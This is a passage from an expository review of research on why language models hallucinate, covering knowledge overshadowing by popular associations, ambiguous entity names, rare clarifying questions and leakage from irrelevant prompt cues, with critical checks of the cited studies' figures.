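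Zhang and colleagues expect $R$ to depend on three quantities. Relative popularity is $P = m/n$, which is 5 in the Dubai example. Model size, $S$, is the number of parameters. Relative length compares the whole prompt with the part that carries the rare condition:

$$L = \frac{\text{len}(X) + \text{len}(x_b)}{\text{len}(x_b)}.$$

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the condition is "singer" and the other six words are shared, so $L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7$. (The definition calls for tokens, but the example counts words.) Changing "singer" to "female folk singer" would make the condition three words and lower $L$ to $(6 + 3)/3 = 3$, which should make the condition harder to overlook.

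In this example the place name overrides the occupation, although "North Korea" is more specific than "singer". A phrase can therefore override a more generic one if it is more strongly associated with some answer, as "North Korea" is with Kim Jong Un.

### A formula for the error rate

The proposed law has one equation for each quantity:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}.$$

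The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ determine how steeply the rate rises, and $P_c$, $L_c$ and $S_c$ are the values at which it would be zero. Each equation applies with the other two quantities held fixed, and no equation combines all three.

Because of the logarithm, every doubling of $P$ adds the same amount, $\alpha \log 2$, to the rate. For illustration, with invented constants $\alpha = 0.2$ and $P_c = 1$ and natural logarithms, the rate is 32 percent at a ratio of 5:1, 46 percent at 10:1 and 60 percent at 20:1. Each doubling adds about 14 percentage points.

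At 160:1, the same equation gives 101.5 percent. The model would have to answer "Dubai" more often for Istanbul events than for Dubai events, which is arithmetically possible but makes no sense as a result of overshadowing. For ratios below $P_c$, the equation gives a negative rate, which is impossible, so it can be right only over a middle range of ratios.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which treats overshadowing as a popular pattern that the model extends too far. They derive an upper limit on the error a model makes when it predicts the popular answer for statements it has not seen:

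$$\text{error on new statements} \lesssim \text{training error} + 2\mu C + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $C$ measures how flexible the model is, $\mu$ shrinks as $L$ grows, and $\delta$ is the probability that the limit fails. More popular statements or a longer shared text lower the limit, so the model should apply the popular answer more reliably to new cases. It would then plausibly also apply that answer to cases where the answer is wrong. But the limit concerns only the popular statements, and its last term falls with the square root of $m$, not with a logarithm, so the argument makes the direction of the effect plausible but does not yield the formula.

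### Training on lopsided data

To test the law, Zhang and colleagues built statements from randomly chosen tokens, which let them control every ratio exactly. They varied $P$ from 2:1 to 100:1, $L$ from 1:1 to 100:1, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. $R$ rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of each.

The study describes the models as trained from scratch on this data, but an appendix mentions fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) when giving the computing time for Llama-2-7B on the same data. Some of the larger models may therefore have started from their pretrained weights. The study lists the data as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another. Both figures are less than a ten-thousandth of Pythia's ordinary training text.

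Random tokens keep the experiment clean but change the task. A model can only get a rare statement right by memorising it as an exception, because nothing about its tokens indicates the correct answer. The same is true of the Istanbul event. The word "African", however, has a meaning that a model can apply to researchers it has read about. A model could be poor at memorising exceptions and still respect a condition it understands, or the reverse.

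The experiments also don't test whether errors depend on the ratio itself. As described, each group contained a single rare statement, and only the number of popular ones varied. The law implies that 100 popular statements against 10 rare ones should produce as many errors as 10 against 1. But a model trained on a fact ten times has more opportunity to learn it, and most facts that people ask about occur more than once in the training text.

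### Is the line straight?

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on invented facts in ordinary English, with questions about dates, places, gender, negation, arithmetic, logic and altered proverbs. They used the lines fitted to the random-token data to predict the error rates, with an average relative error of only 8.0 percent. For a true rate of 50 percent, the prediction would typically be about 46 or 54 percent.

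However, the test was small. Each ratio had ten groups with one rare statement each, so a single statement changes the rate in any one run by ten percentage points. Averaging over five runs reduces the noise from training but adds no new statements.

The result is also hard to reconcile with this study's precursor, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). At a ratio of 10:1, it reported a rate of 78.5 percent for Llama-2-7B on random tokens but 51.2 percent on questions about places. Using the first figure to predict the second would give a relative error of 53 percent. Either the data or settings changed between the two studies, or the constants vary more from task to task than an average error of 8.0 percent suggests.

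The 2024 figures can be used to check the formula. The ratio doubles from 25:1 to 50:1 and again from 50:1 to 100:1, so if the formula holds, both steps should add the same number of points. The table shows the figures for questions about places.

| Model | 10:1 (percent) | 25:1 (percent) | 50:1 (percent) | 100:1 (percent) | Rise from 25:1 to 50:1 (points) | Rise from 50:1 to 100:1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
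| Llama-2-7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 70.5 | 2.8 | 14.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 28.8 | 40.2 | 52.4 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 23.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 32.6 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 67.9 | 3.7 | 12.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 | 9.0 | 17.4 |

The rate rises with the ratio in every row, which is good evidence that lopsided data cause this error. But in four of the five models, the second doubling of the ratio raised the rate about two to five times as much as the first. The second increase was also larger for questions about dates in four of the five models.

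On random tokens, by contrast, where the rates were already high, the second doubling added less than the first in eight of nine models. Llama-2-7B, for example, rose from 86.2 to 96.3 percent and then to 100.0. An S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off towards 100 percent, would fit both patterns better than a straight line.

The claim that larger models overshadow more is weaker still. Much of the evidence comes from comparing models of different families, such as Llama-2-7B and Pythia-410M, which differ in both training data and size. Within the Pythia family, the 2024 study found average rates of 77.3 percent for the 160-million-parameter model and 82.1 percent for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, while the three sizes in between averaged between 78 and 79 percent. At 100:1, the smallest Pythia model made the error 95.8 percent of the time, more often than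 the largest, at 92.7 percent.

### Does the error disappear with more training?

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-token experiment in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch at ratios of 5:1, 25:1 and 100:1, and tested them on 500 popular and 500 rare statements after each pass through the data. The relative rate often climbed to nearly 100 percent early in training and finally fell to zero.

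Their explanation is that training reduces whatever contributes most to the total error. At first, the popular statements contribute most because there are so many of them, so the model learns to give the popular answer everywhere. Once it has learned them, most of the remaining error comes from the rare statements, and the model starts to learn these too.

This is a problem for the law because $R$ then depends on when the researcher stops training. Larger models went through the cycle faster, so at some points a larger model would make fewer of these errors than a smaller one, contrary to the equation for $S$. Higher ratios also led to faster recovery, contrary to the equation for $P$, but Huang and colleagues point out an explanation for this that doesn't count against the law. They kept the total amount of data fixed, so a set with a ratio of 100:1 contained fewer groups and fewer exceptions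 to memorise. With statements of six tokens each, the 5:1 set would hold about 17 times as many rare statements as the 100:1 set.

A second data set used invented facts in English, such as a "Starfire Crystal Engine" that produces "Pure Nova" energy under five conditions and "Quantum Flux" under a sixth. Models recovered more slowly on these facts than on random tokens, and recovery took longer as the amount of data grew. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained on trillions of varied tokens never fully recover, which would explain why finished models still make the error. That is plausible but untested, since their largest training set had 26 million tokens.

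### Five requests to Olmo

Evidence from ordinary training is much more limited. Zhang and colleagues gave requests of the form "Tell me some famous..." to Olmo-7B, an open model whose training text, Dolma, is public. They then compared how often the common and the rare combination occur in Dolma, such as mentions of male and female AI scientists.

| Request | Answers that broke a condition | Mentions in Dolma, common to rare |
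|---|---|---|
| Outstanding female AI scientists | Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, a female journalist | 431 to 0 |
| Outstanding male nurses | A woman, at least one footballer | 112,177 to 5,124 |
| Outstanding black scientists | Three people whom the study lists as white or Asian, an actress | 120,650 to 15,204 |
| Famous homosexual marriages | Barack and Michelle Obama | 15,446 to 4,045 |
| Who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity? | Albert Einstein | 11,365 to 7,265 |

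In every row, the model neglected the condition that was rarer in the training text, as the theory predicts. For example, it listed LeCun and Bengio, who are famous AI scientists, even though the prompt asked for women.

However, Olmo's answers do not match Zhang and colleagues' claim that it consistently satisfied the occupation condition and ignored the other one. The journalist, the footballer and the actress all broke the occupation condition. Some answers satisfied both conditions, including Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher, and two of the three married couples (though Olmo got one husband's name wrong).

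Li's name also casts doubt on the counts, because Olmo could hardly have named a female AI scientist if Dolma mentioned none. The text about Li presumably describes her work without using a phrase included in the count. Counting descriptions such as "female AI scientist" therefore misses much of what a model learns about the people who fit them.

Five hand-picked requests can't give an error rate, and there were no matched requests for comparison. A better test would prompt the model many times for machine-learning researchers from Africa, Canada and China, changing only the place name, and count how many of the wrong names belong to world-famous researchers from somewhere else. It would also have to check that the model can name African researchers, since a model that can't might answer "Bengio" for lack of a correct name.

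### The dead cat

The training data of commercial assistants are secret, so outside researchers cannot calculate $P$ for them. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the length of the prompt instead. They asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when the box was opened, and it correctly answered 0 percent. A longer version of the prompt listed the contents of the box, starting with a dead cat and continuing with the radioactive material from the original thought experiment. GPT-4o then answered 50 percent, as if the cat had gone in alive.

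They interpret this as an effect of $L$, since the word "dead" made up a smaller share of the longer prompt. But the added list of apparatus also makes the prompt look much more like textbook descriptions of Schrödinger's cat, and the altered riddles suggest that such a resemblance can be enough to bring back the standard answer. To separate the two explanations, one could instead add the same number of words about the colour of the box or the weather outside. If GPT-4o still answered 0 percent, the cause would be the resemblance, not the length. The study reports only one answer to each version, so chance may also have played a part.

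Another result from the 2024 study is evidence against the length explanation. Zhang and colleagues repeated the neglected condition in the prompt. Writing a one-word condition twice in a prompt with six other words lowers $L$ from 7 to 4, so the law predicts fewer errors. On a set of prompts called Celebrity, the error rate rose slightly for Mistral-7B (from 80.6 to 82.7 percent) and Llama-2-7B (from 82.7 to 83.3), and fell for Llama-2-13B (from 86.1 to 80.8). The prediction therefore failed for two of the three models, although repeating a word is not the same as describing the condition at greater length.

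Their last example of a large model is DeepSeek-V3, which answered "Kaplan, Yi Tay" when asked who wrote a paper titled "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". Jared Kaplan is the lead author of a more famous paper on scaling laws, so the familiar phrase probably did introduce the wrong name. But Yi Tay is the correct lead author, so the rest of the title also influenced the answer.

### Asking for scholars by field and period

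Requests for experts are closer to the question about African researchers, and the answers are easy to check against academic records. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to recommend physicists. The models mostly named real scientists, but they were less accurate when the request specified a field, a period or a level of seniority. The models also consistently favoured senior and highly cited scholars.

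Overshadowing would produce this pattern, because a model that ignored "early-career" would list the famous people in the field. But a narrower request also has fewer correct answers, and they are people who appear less often in the training data, so accuracy would fall even if the model gave full weight to every condition. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to count how many wrong names fit the general description but not the added condition.

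*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same main title, covered 43 models and six disciplines. It found that the accuracy of the lists depended mainly on the field, seniority and number of names requested, so specific conditions still matter for a much larger range of models. Prompts that mentioned South Africa led to less accurate lists, but the location was part of the role the prompt set up and did not restrict which scholars the model could name. The result therefore doesn't show models dropping a condition like "African".

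### Do famous wrong answers attract models?

If popular associations suppress rarer ones, models should also favor well-known wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. For example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the correct answer was the lesser-known Marie de' Medici. Such questions don't necessarily include a condition that the model could overlook, so they test only whether models favor familiar names.

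The study used 12,210 questions and 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and three were selected as options based on the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages. In the "Popular Trap" version, all three were more popular than the right answer. The headline result, that models chose popular wrong answers 66 percent of the time in this version, comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite on one of the four question sets.

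But every wrong answer in the trap is popular by design, so a model that guessed at random would also choose many popular wrong answers. Accuracy is a better measure, because it should fall when the wrong options become more tempting. These are the percentages of correct answers on the same question set:

| Wrong options | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
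| Chosen at random | 44.9 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 29.3 |
| All more popular than the right answer | 45.5 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 33.6 |
| One very popular, two moderately popular | 40.3 | 34.8 | 27.3 | 26.1 |
| All less popular than the right answer | 44.9 | 41.8 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

Making all the wrong options popular did not lower accuracy in any of these models by more than 0.1 points, and Gemma did better. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names are sometimes easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. The mixture in the third row did lower accuracy, by 3 to 6 points. If popularity were the cause, the trap should have lowered it more. (Where a question lacked suitable wrong answers for the third or fourth row, they used random ones, which may hide part of a difference.)

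The paper's other measures have the same weakness as its headline result. The correlation between a correct choice and the popularity of the chosen option was −0.89, but it has to be negative however the model chooses, because the right answer in the trap is always the least popular. Of the errors in the trap, 29 percent were on questions that the same model got right when the wrong options were obscure. But accuracy was about the same in both versions, so there must have been roughly as many questions that a model got right in the trap and wrong when the wrong options were obscure.

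A version with "None of the above" as the correct answer is a fairer test. It offered one very popular wrong name and two obscure ones. Models chose "None of the above" 11 percent of the time and the popular name 34 percent, which leaves 55 percent for the two obscure names together. The popular name made up 38 percent of the wrong choices, compared with an expected 33 percent if popularity made no difference. That is a slight preference at most, and some of it may be due to the popular names also being a little more plausible.

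Larger commercial models did have lower reported accuracy in the trap. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1 to 58.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8 to 55.4, and OpenAI's o1-mini from 70.1 to 64.5. But Claude is also reported to have chosen one of the two most popular options 50.5 percent of the time. The right answer is never among those options in the trap, so the two shares can't total more than 100 percent, yet they total 109. The totals for Gemini and o1-mini also exceed 100, so at least one of the two figures for each model must be wrong. The drops would otherwise be the study's best evidence that famous wrong answers mislead models.

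## How do models resolve ambiguous names and stray cues?

When a name such as Michael Jordan fits more than one person, models almost never ask which one the user means. They tend to choose the better-known person, sometimes even when the rest of the prompt rules that person out. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt also changes the answer surprisingly often, although accuracy falls by only a few percentage points in the largest test.

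### Two men called Abe Lincoln

An American president and a trombonist were both called Abe Lincoln. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) distinguish questions that apply to everyone with a given name from those that apply to only one person. "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" applies to both men, while "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" applies only to the trombonist.

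A model that gives Kentucky as Lincoln's birthplace may mislead someone who meant the musician. It isn't hallucinating by the usual definitions, though, because the answer is true of the president and the prompt allows the name to refer to him. But a model that says Lincoln was a president and played no instrument has kept a reading that the question rules out, and its answer is false of the man the user asked about.

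Stray cues can cause clear errors too. If a prompt mentions a Honda Civic and then asks for the original language of a French film, the answer "Japanese" is false and unsupported by the prompt. An answer is harder to call wrong when the question has no right answer. After "He likes yellow. He works as a", any job the model gives is invented, and the colour only influences which one.

Chen and colleagues tested systems that find Wikipedia articles, not language models, but their design applies to both. They asked about several people with the same name, because a system that always returns the most famous person's article would seem to tell them apart if it were tested only on that person. The best system put the right article first for 77.1 percent of questions about the most popular person with a name and 59.1 percent of questions about the others. A simple method that only compares words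 scored 28.2 and 7.3 percent. Unlike a language model, that method learns no associations from training text, so a preference for famous people can have other causes. These results also mean that an assistant with a search tool may receive an article about the wrong person before it starts to answer.

### Boeing's date of birth

In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested whether six models choose the reading that a question calls for. They used 49 company names that can also refer to an animal (Jaguar), a fruit (Apple), a mythical figure (Nike), a person (Boeing), a place (Patagonia) or an abstract idea (Harmony). They first checked that every model could describe both readings when the prompt specified which one, as in "Tell me about fruit Apple". A model that later fails to recognise Boeing as a person has therefore already described him in this check.

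To find each model's preferred reading, the researchers asked it to group the names in each category by what they had in common. All six models read the animal and fruit names in their ordinary sense and the people and place names as companies. This measure is imperfect because a list that includes Ford, Dell and Philips suggests companies, regardless of how a model would read "Tesla" by itself.

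The main test asked for a property that fits only one reading of the name, such as a founding year or a date of birth. A second version also named the type, as in "person Boeing". The table shows how often models used the right reading, whether or not the detail they gave was correct.

| Model | Preferred reading, type not named (percent) | Preferred reading, type named (percent) | Other reading, type not named (percent) | Other reading, type named (percent) |
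|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 87.8 | 95.9 | 63.3 | 69.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6 | 100.0 | 63.3 | 87.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.6 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.8 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | 85.4 | 99.0 | 74.5 | 85.1 |

Naming the type almost eliminated errors on the preferred reading, but models still missed the other reading 15 percent of the time. These are the clearest hallucinations in the study. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing was a corporation and not a person. (Sedova and colleagues give the average accuracy with the type named as 90.5 percent, but the figures for the six models average 92.0.)

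Some of the errors made when no type is named are debatable. The speed of "Jaguar" could mean a car's speed, and towns such as Hershey have founding years, as companies do. Sedova and colleagues acknowledge that some of the properties may themselves be ambiguous.

One study suggests that models prefer the meaning that appeared more often in their training data, which it estimates from visits to Wikipedia pages. The page on the company Boeing gets nearly 1.5 times as many visits as the page on its founder, and no model gave a date of birth for "Boeing" alone. The page on the inventor Tesla gets more visits than the page on the car company, and models tended to treat "Tesla" as a person when asked for a date of birth. Gemma, for example, gave 10 July 1856.

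A ratio of 1.5 to 1 seems too small to explain why every model failed on Boeing. Page visits may understate the imbalance, because writers usually call the company "Boeing" and the man "William Boeing". *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Wikipedia popularity correlates strongly with how often an entity appears in training text. But its method relies on names that refer to only one entity, so it is less informative about a name shared by two. A more direct test would be to count how often "Boeing" refers to the company and how often it refers to the man in a public training text.

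Sedova and colleagues also asked the models to confirm their own answers, and no model confirmed all of its own. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that same date as the correct one. So a model can interpret a name correctly and give the right fact, but still contradict itself.

### Do models ask which reading is meant?

A model could avoid choosing the wrong reading by asking the user. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested how often ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do this. They used 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches for which annotators listed the possible readings and the answer to each. Some ambiguous questions contain a name that several people share, such as "Who is Ben Stone?". Others ask about a role with several versions, such as "Who played Annie?",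 since different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

Models typically answered more than 95 percent of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on up to about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer.

When Su and Cardie instead asked models whether a question was ambiguous, most identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. They conclude that models often recognise ambiguity without showing it. However, most models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that labelled every question ambiguous would identify 100 percent of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90 percent of the clear questions but only 15 to 27 percent of the ambiguous ones. The models may therefore recognise ambiguity less well than the study's title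 suggests.

Su and Cardie think models learn not to express their uncertainty because human raters reward answers that seem helpful. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing models trained with different rewards. Their task also called for an answer, which may have discouraged clarifying questions.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with 1,832 AmbigQA questions and no special instructions. The six models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen3, asked for clarification or declined to answer only 3 percent of the time. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer assistants may ask more often.

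Failing to ask which meaning the user intended isn't a hallucination if the answer fits a permissible reading of the question. A model can also show which reading it chose, for example by mentioning the FIFA World Cup before it names a host country. Baan and colleagues found that models often dropped such phrases when asked for short answers. Accuracy hardly changed, but users could no longer see which reading the model had chosen.

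### When the user spells out the meaning

Researchers can also use AmbigQA to test whether a model changes its answer when the question specifies the reading. For example, "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has two answers, because Merry Clayton sang on the recording and Lisa Fischer sang on tour. For each ambiguous question, Baan and colleagues randomly chose one reading as the one the user intended. They then gave models either the original question or a version that stated that reading.

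They scored each answer twice, first counting only the intended reading as correct and then accepting any listed reading. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model correctly answered a question other than the one the user meant.

| Model | Correct for the intended reading: original, clarified (percent) | Correct for any reading: original, clarified (percent) | Correct only for another reading: original, clarified (percent) |
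|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1, 68.7 | 75.6, 74.2 | 16.5, 5.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1, 42.8 | 52.4, 49.3 | 12.3, 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1, 33.7 | 43.2, 40.3 | 10.1, 6.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9, 36.3 | 44.8, 41.2 | 10.9, 4.9 |

Stating the intended reading reduced answers to other readings by one to two thirds. Those that remained made up 5 to 7 percent of all answers, or roughly 8 to 11 percent of answers to ambiguous questions, since only 58.5 percent of the questions were ambiguous. In these cases, the model seems to have kept a reading that the question excluded.

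But the model may also have lacked the fact it needed. If it doesn't know who sang on tour, it might name Merry Clayton because hers is the only name it associates with the song. Baan and colleagues mention this possibility, and the Qwen3-8B figures fit it. Clarifying the question reduced that model's answers to other readings by 3.5 points but raised its correct answers by only 0.6 points. The evidence from company names is less open to this explanation, because those models had already described both readings.

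The comparison also estimates how much ambiguity affects accuracy on the same questions. Clarifying them raised accuracy by 9.6 points for Gemini but by less than 5 for the other five models. Su and Cardie's models were right on 46 percent of ambiguous questions and 54 percent of clear ones, but the two sets contained different questions, so the ambiguous ones may have been harder for other reasons.

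Baan and colleagues then tried to make models ask for clarification more often. Their method, belief-augmented generation, has a model answer the same question ten times and then shows it the ten answers. If the answers reflect different readings of the question, the model should ask the user which one they meant. If the answers contradict each other on the facts, it should decline to answer.

With the best instructions for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 points. However, this measure excludes questions that a model declined to answer, and most of the Qwen models' gain came from declining. Models were also poor at choosing when to ask for clarification. When they used the method, on average only 55 to 64 percent of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, about the same as the share among all questions. When the ten answers named different actors, models sometimes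 hallucinated film adaptations to explain the disagreement and asked which one the user meant.

### From Honda to "Japanese"

*Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested cues that, unlike ambiguous names, have nothing to do with the question. Each prompt put an unrelated sentence, such as "Honda Civic, produced by Honda.", before an unfinished factual statement, such as "The original language of A Secret was". The researchers paired each of 27,600 statements, covering 39 types of fact, with about 3,900 unrelated sentences, for a total of 106 million prompts. They tested base versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia.

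The added sentence changed 38.3 percent of Llama-3 8B's answers and 48.0 percent of Mistral 7B's. But accuracy fell only from 47.2 to 43.1 percent for Llama and from 38.2 to 35.3 percent for Mistral. In most of the changed cases, the model must have either replaced one wrong answer with another or gained correct answers about as often as it lost them. Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss most of the changes, but counting every change as harmful would exaggerate the damage.

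Some of the changes may not depend on the content of the added sentence. Llama completed "Alpha Island is a part of the continent of" with "Alpha" when the statement stood alone, with "Asia" after a sentence about Buddhism and with "Europe" after one about Switzerland. Any preceding factual sentence might prompt the model to name a real continent. The stray paragraph on plant cells also changed which capital the models named, although it contained no hint of an answer.

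*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) studies whether moods carry over into unrelated text. It puts a happy, sad or neutral sentence before an opening such as "Her passion is". The neutral sentence, "I walked down the hallway", helps to separate the effect of mood from the effect of adding any sentence, which comparing prompts only with and without an extra sentence can't do.

Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as coming from the added sentence if it was among the model's three most probable answers with the sentence but not among its ten most probable without it. The top answer met this test in about a quarter of prompts for Llama and Mistral and a third for Pythia. The larger Llama-3 70B and Pythia 12B did little better than the smaller models.

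They propose that a model forms such an answer by combining a class from the question, such as "languages", with a feature from the stray sentence, such as Honda's home country, to get "Japanese". If the question asks for a place, the same sentence can lead to "Japan". In a sample of 500 of these answers, 81.6 percent used a recognisable feature of the sentence, 84.4 percent belonged to the right class and 71.0 percent did both.

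The 71.0 percent is close to the 68.9 percent expected if the two properties were independent (0.816 × 0.844). Most answers have both properties, but this is weak evidence that a special process combines them. People looking for a connection between a sentence and an answer may also find one that did not influence the model.

A statistical test deals with that last problem. For each of 100 sentences $C$ and an associated answer $a$, Cheng and colleagues calculated

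$$\text{PMI}(C,a) = \log\frac{P(C,a)}{P(C)\,P(a)},$$

which would be zero if the sentence made no difference to how often the answer appeared. The average was about 4. With natural logarithms, that means the answer typically appeared with its own sentence about 55 times as often as chance would predict.

Measurements inside Llama also fit the proposal. Cheng and colleagues translated the model's internal state into words at successive layers (the stages of computation between prompt and answer). In the earlier of these layers, the most probable word was "languages". In one example, "English" replaced it later, and "Japanese" became the most probable only at the end.

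They then blocked the flow of information from the stray sentence at two layers, in 1,000 cases where the model had favored the answer based on that sentence. In 465 of these cases, the model switched to an answer based on the question. Blocking the flow at two random layers had a much smaller effect on the probabilities. An answer based on the question can still be wrong, so these switches did not necessarily all correct errors.

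Cheng and colleagues argue that models do more than repeat word patterns from training, since they are unlikely to have seen these particular pairs of sentences. But the results don't rule out an explanation based on training co-occurrence. "Japanese" often appears near both "Honda" and "language", so a model that added up the two associations could give the same answer. Pythia's training text is public, so researchers could check whether co-occurrence counts predict its errors.

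### Copied words and leaking associations

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models assign a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one such as "Promotion" that has no association with the question. The probability could rise 10-fold to 100-fold, but it usually started between 0.001 and 0.1 percent, so the token would seldom become the most likely answer. This effect also can't explain "Japanese" in the Honda example, because the word wasn't in the prompt.

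False sentences had a stronger effect than true ones. In prompts that asked which continent Greece is on, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia". A counterfactual statement about one country can therefore influence an answer about another. But Niu and colleagues measured probabilities, not how many more wrong answers this causes.

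They also found that a stray sentence can help. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia came first, "Spanish" became the most probable continuation.

Other research studies how stray concepts in a prompt influence open-ended text. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this influence semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* They wrote 109 prompts and paired each with a control that left out the stray concept. When given "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o answered "eucalyptus leaves". A pair counts as leakage if the answer to the full prompt is closer in meaning to the concept than the answer to the control is, and as half if the two are equally close.

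If the concept had no influence, the average rate would be 50 percent. For the 13 models it ranged from 61 to 86 percent, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. The rate would be 75 percent if the concept influenced half of the answers and the rest were coin tosses, so it is not the share of answers affected. Human judges, who did not know the purpose of the study, found a rate of 66.7 percent for Llama-3 70B Instruct, somewhat below the automatic scores.

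Most of these answers aren't clear hallucinations, since any favourite food would be invented. The idioms are better evidence because the context rules out their literal meaning. In one prompt, a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak and stayed at home the next day because of an injury. GPT-4o wrote that she had hurt her ankle. The literal meaning of "feet" seems to have influenced the answer.

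Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than their base versions. Gonen and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards less generic answers, which would make models more likely to draw on any detail in the prompt. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), which studies whether hidden words influence a model's writing, cites a 2025 analysis in which larger models leaked more.

Readers might also assume that the koalas matter to the rest of the story, since writers seldom mention a detail for no reason. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, therefore changed who likes koalas: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. So leakage doesn't depend on building up a picture of one person, but the models may still be writing a story in which Henry's liking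 for koalas has something to do with Michael.

The question in their second experiment was closer to a factual one. They told the model that someone had walked past a store, or mentioned some other stereotyped concept, and asked for the person's likely gender. The prompt did not contain the answer. Concepts associated with women, such as a cosmetics store, raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2 percent to 34.8 percent, even though the person had nothing to do with them. Across all the concepts, the average shift towards the stereotype was 73 percent as large as when the person shopped at the store or otherwise engaged with the concept.

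The control described only someone walking down the street, so some of the rise to 34.8 percent may come from mentioning any specific place or activity. Gender-neutral concepts also moved the base models slightly towards female pronouns. Averaging the effects of male and female concepts cancels this bias, and a clear shift remains.

### Do numbers and negations cause hallucinations?

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur blame much more common features of prompts. In *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA* (2025), they tested three Gemma 2 models. A second study, *SYMLoc* (2025), added two Llama models. Both examined modifiers, named entities, numbers, negation and exceptions. An example of an exception is a question about which mammal lays eggs. The questions came from HaluEval and TruthfulQA, two tests of hallucination. For each feature $S$ they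 calculated

$$\text{rate}(S) = \frac{\text{wrong answers to questions containing } S}{\text{all questions containing } S} \times 100.$$

The table gives the rates for open-ended questions, with HaluEval first and TruthfulQA second.

| Feature | Gemma-2-2B, first study (percent) | Gemma-2-2B, *SYMLoc* (percent) | Gemma-2-9B, *SYMLoc* (percent) | Gemma-2-27B, both studies (percent) | Llama-3.1-8B, *SYMLoc* (percent) |
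|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifiers | 84.8, 89.1 | 84.4, 99.7 | 79.4, 99.2 | 77.2, 86.2 | 82.6, 91.5 |
| Named entities | 83.9, 89.0 | 83.6, 99.7 | 78.5, 99.4 | 76.4, 88.5 | 81.9, 94.5 |
| Numbers | 83.2, 96.0 | 85.4, 100 | 80.4, 100 | 76.3, 94.0 | 82.0, 92.5 |
| Negation | 70.0, 91.7 | 82.3, 99.1 | 74.9, 99.1 | 80.0, 95.8 | 81.1, 96.3 |
| Exceptions | 100, 94.4 | 90.9, 100 | 81.8, 100 | 80.0, 90.7 | 83.8, 93.5 |

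Lamba and colleagues interpret the high rates as evidence that the features trigger hallucinations, but neither study includes matched questions without the feature. A model that gets 84 percent of all questions wrong will also be wrong on about 84 percent of questions containing numbers, even if the numbers make no difference.

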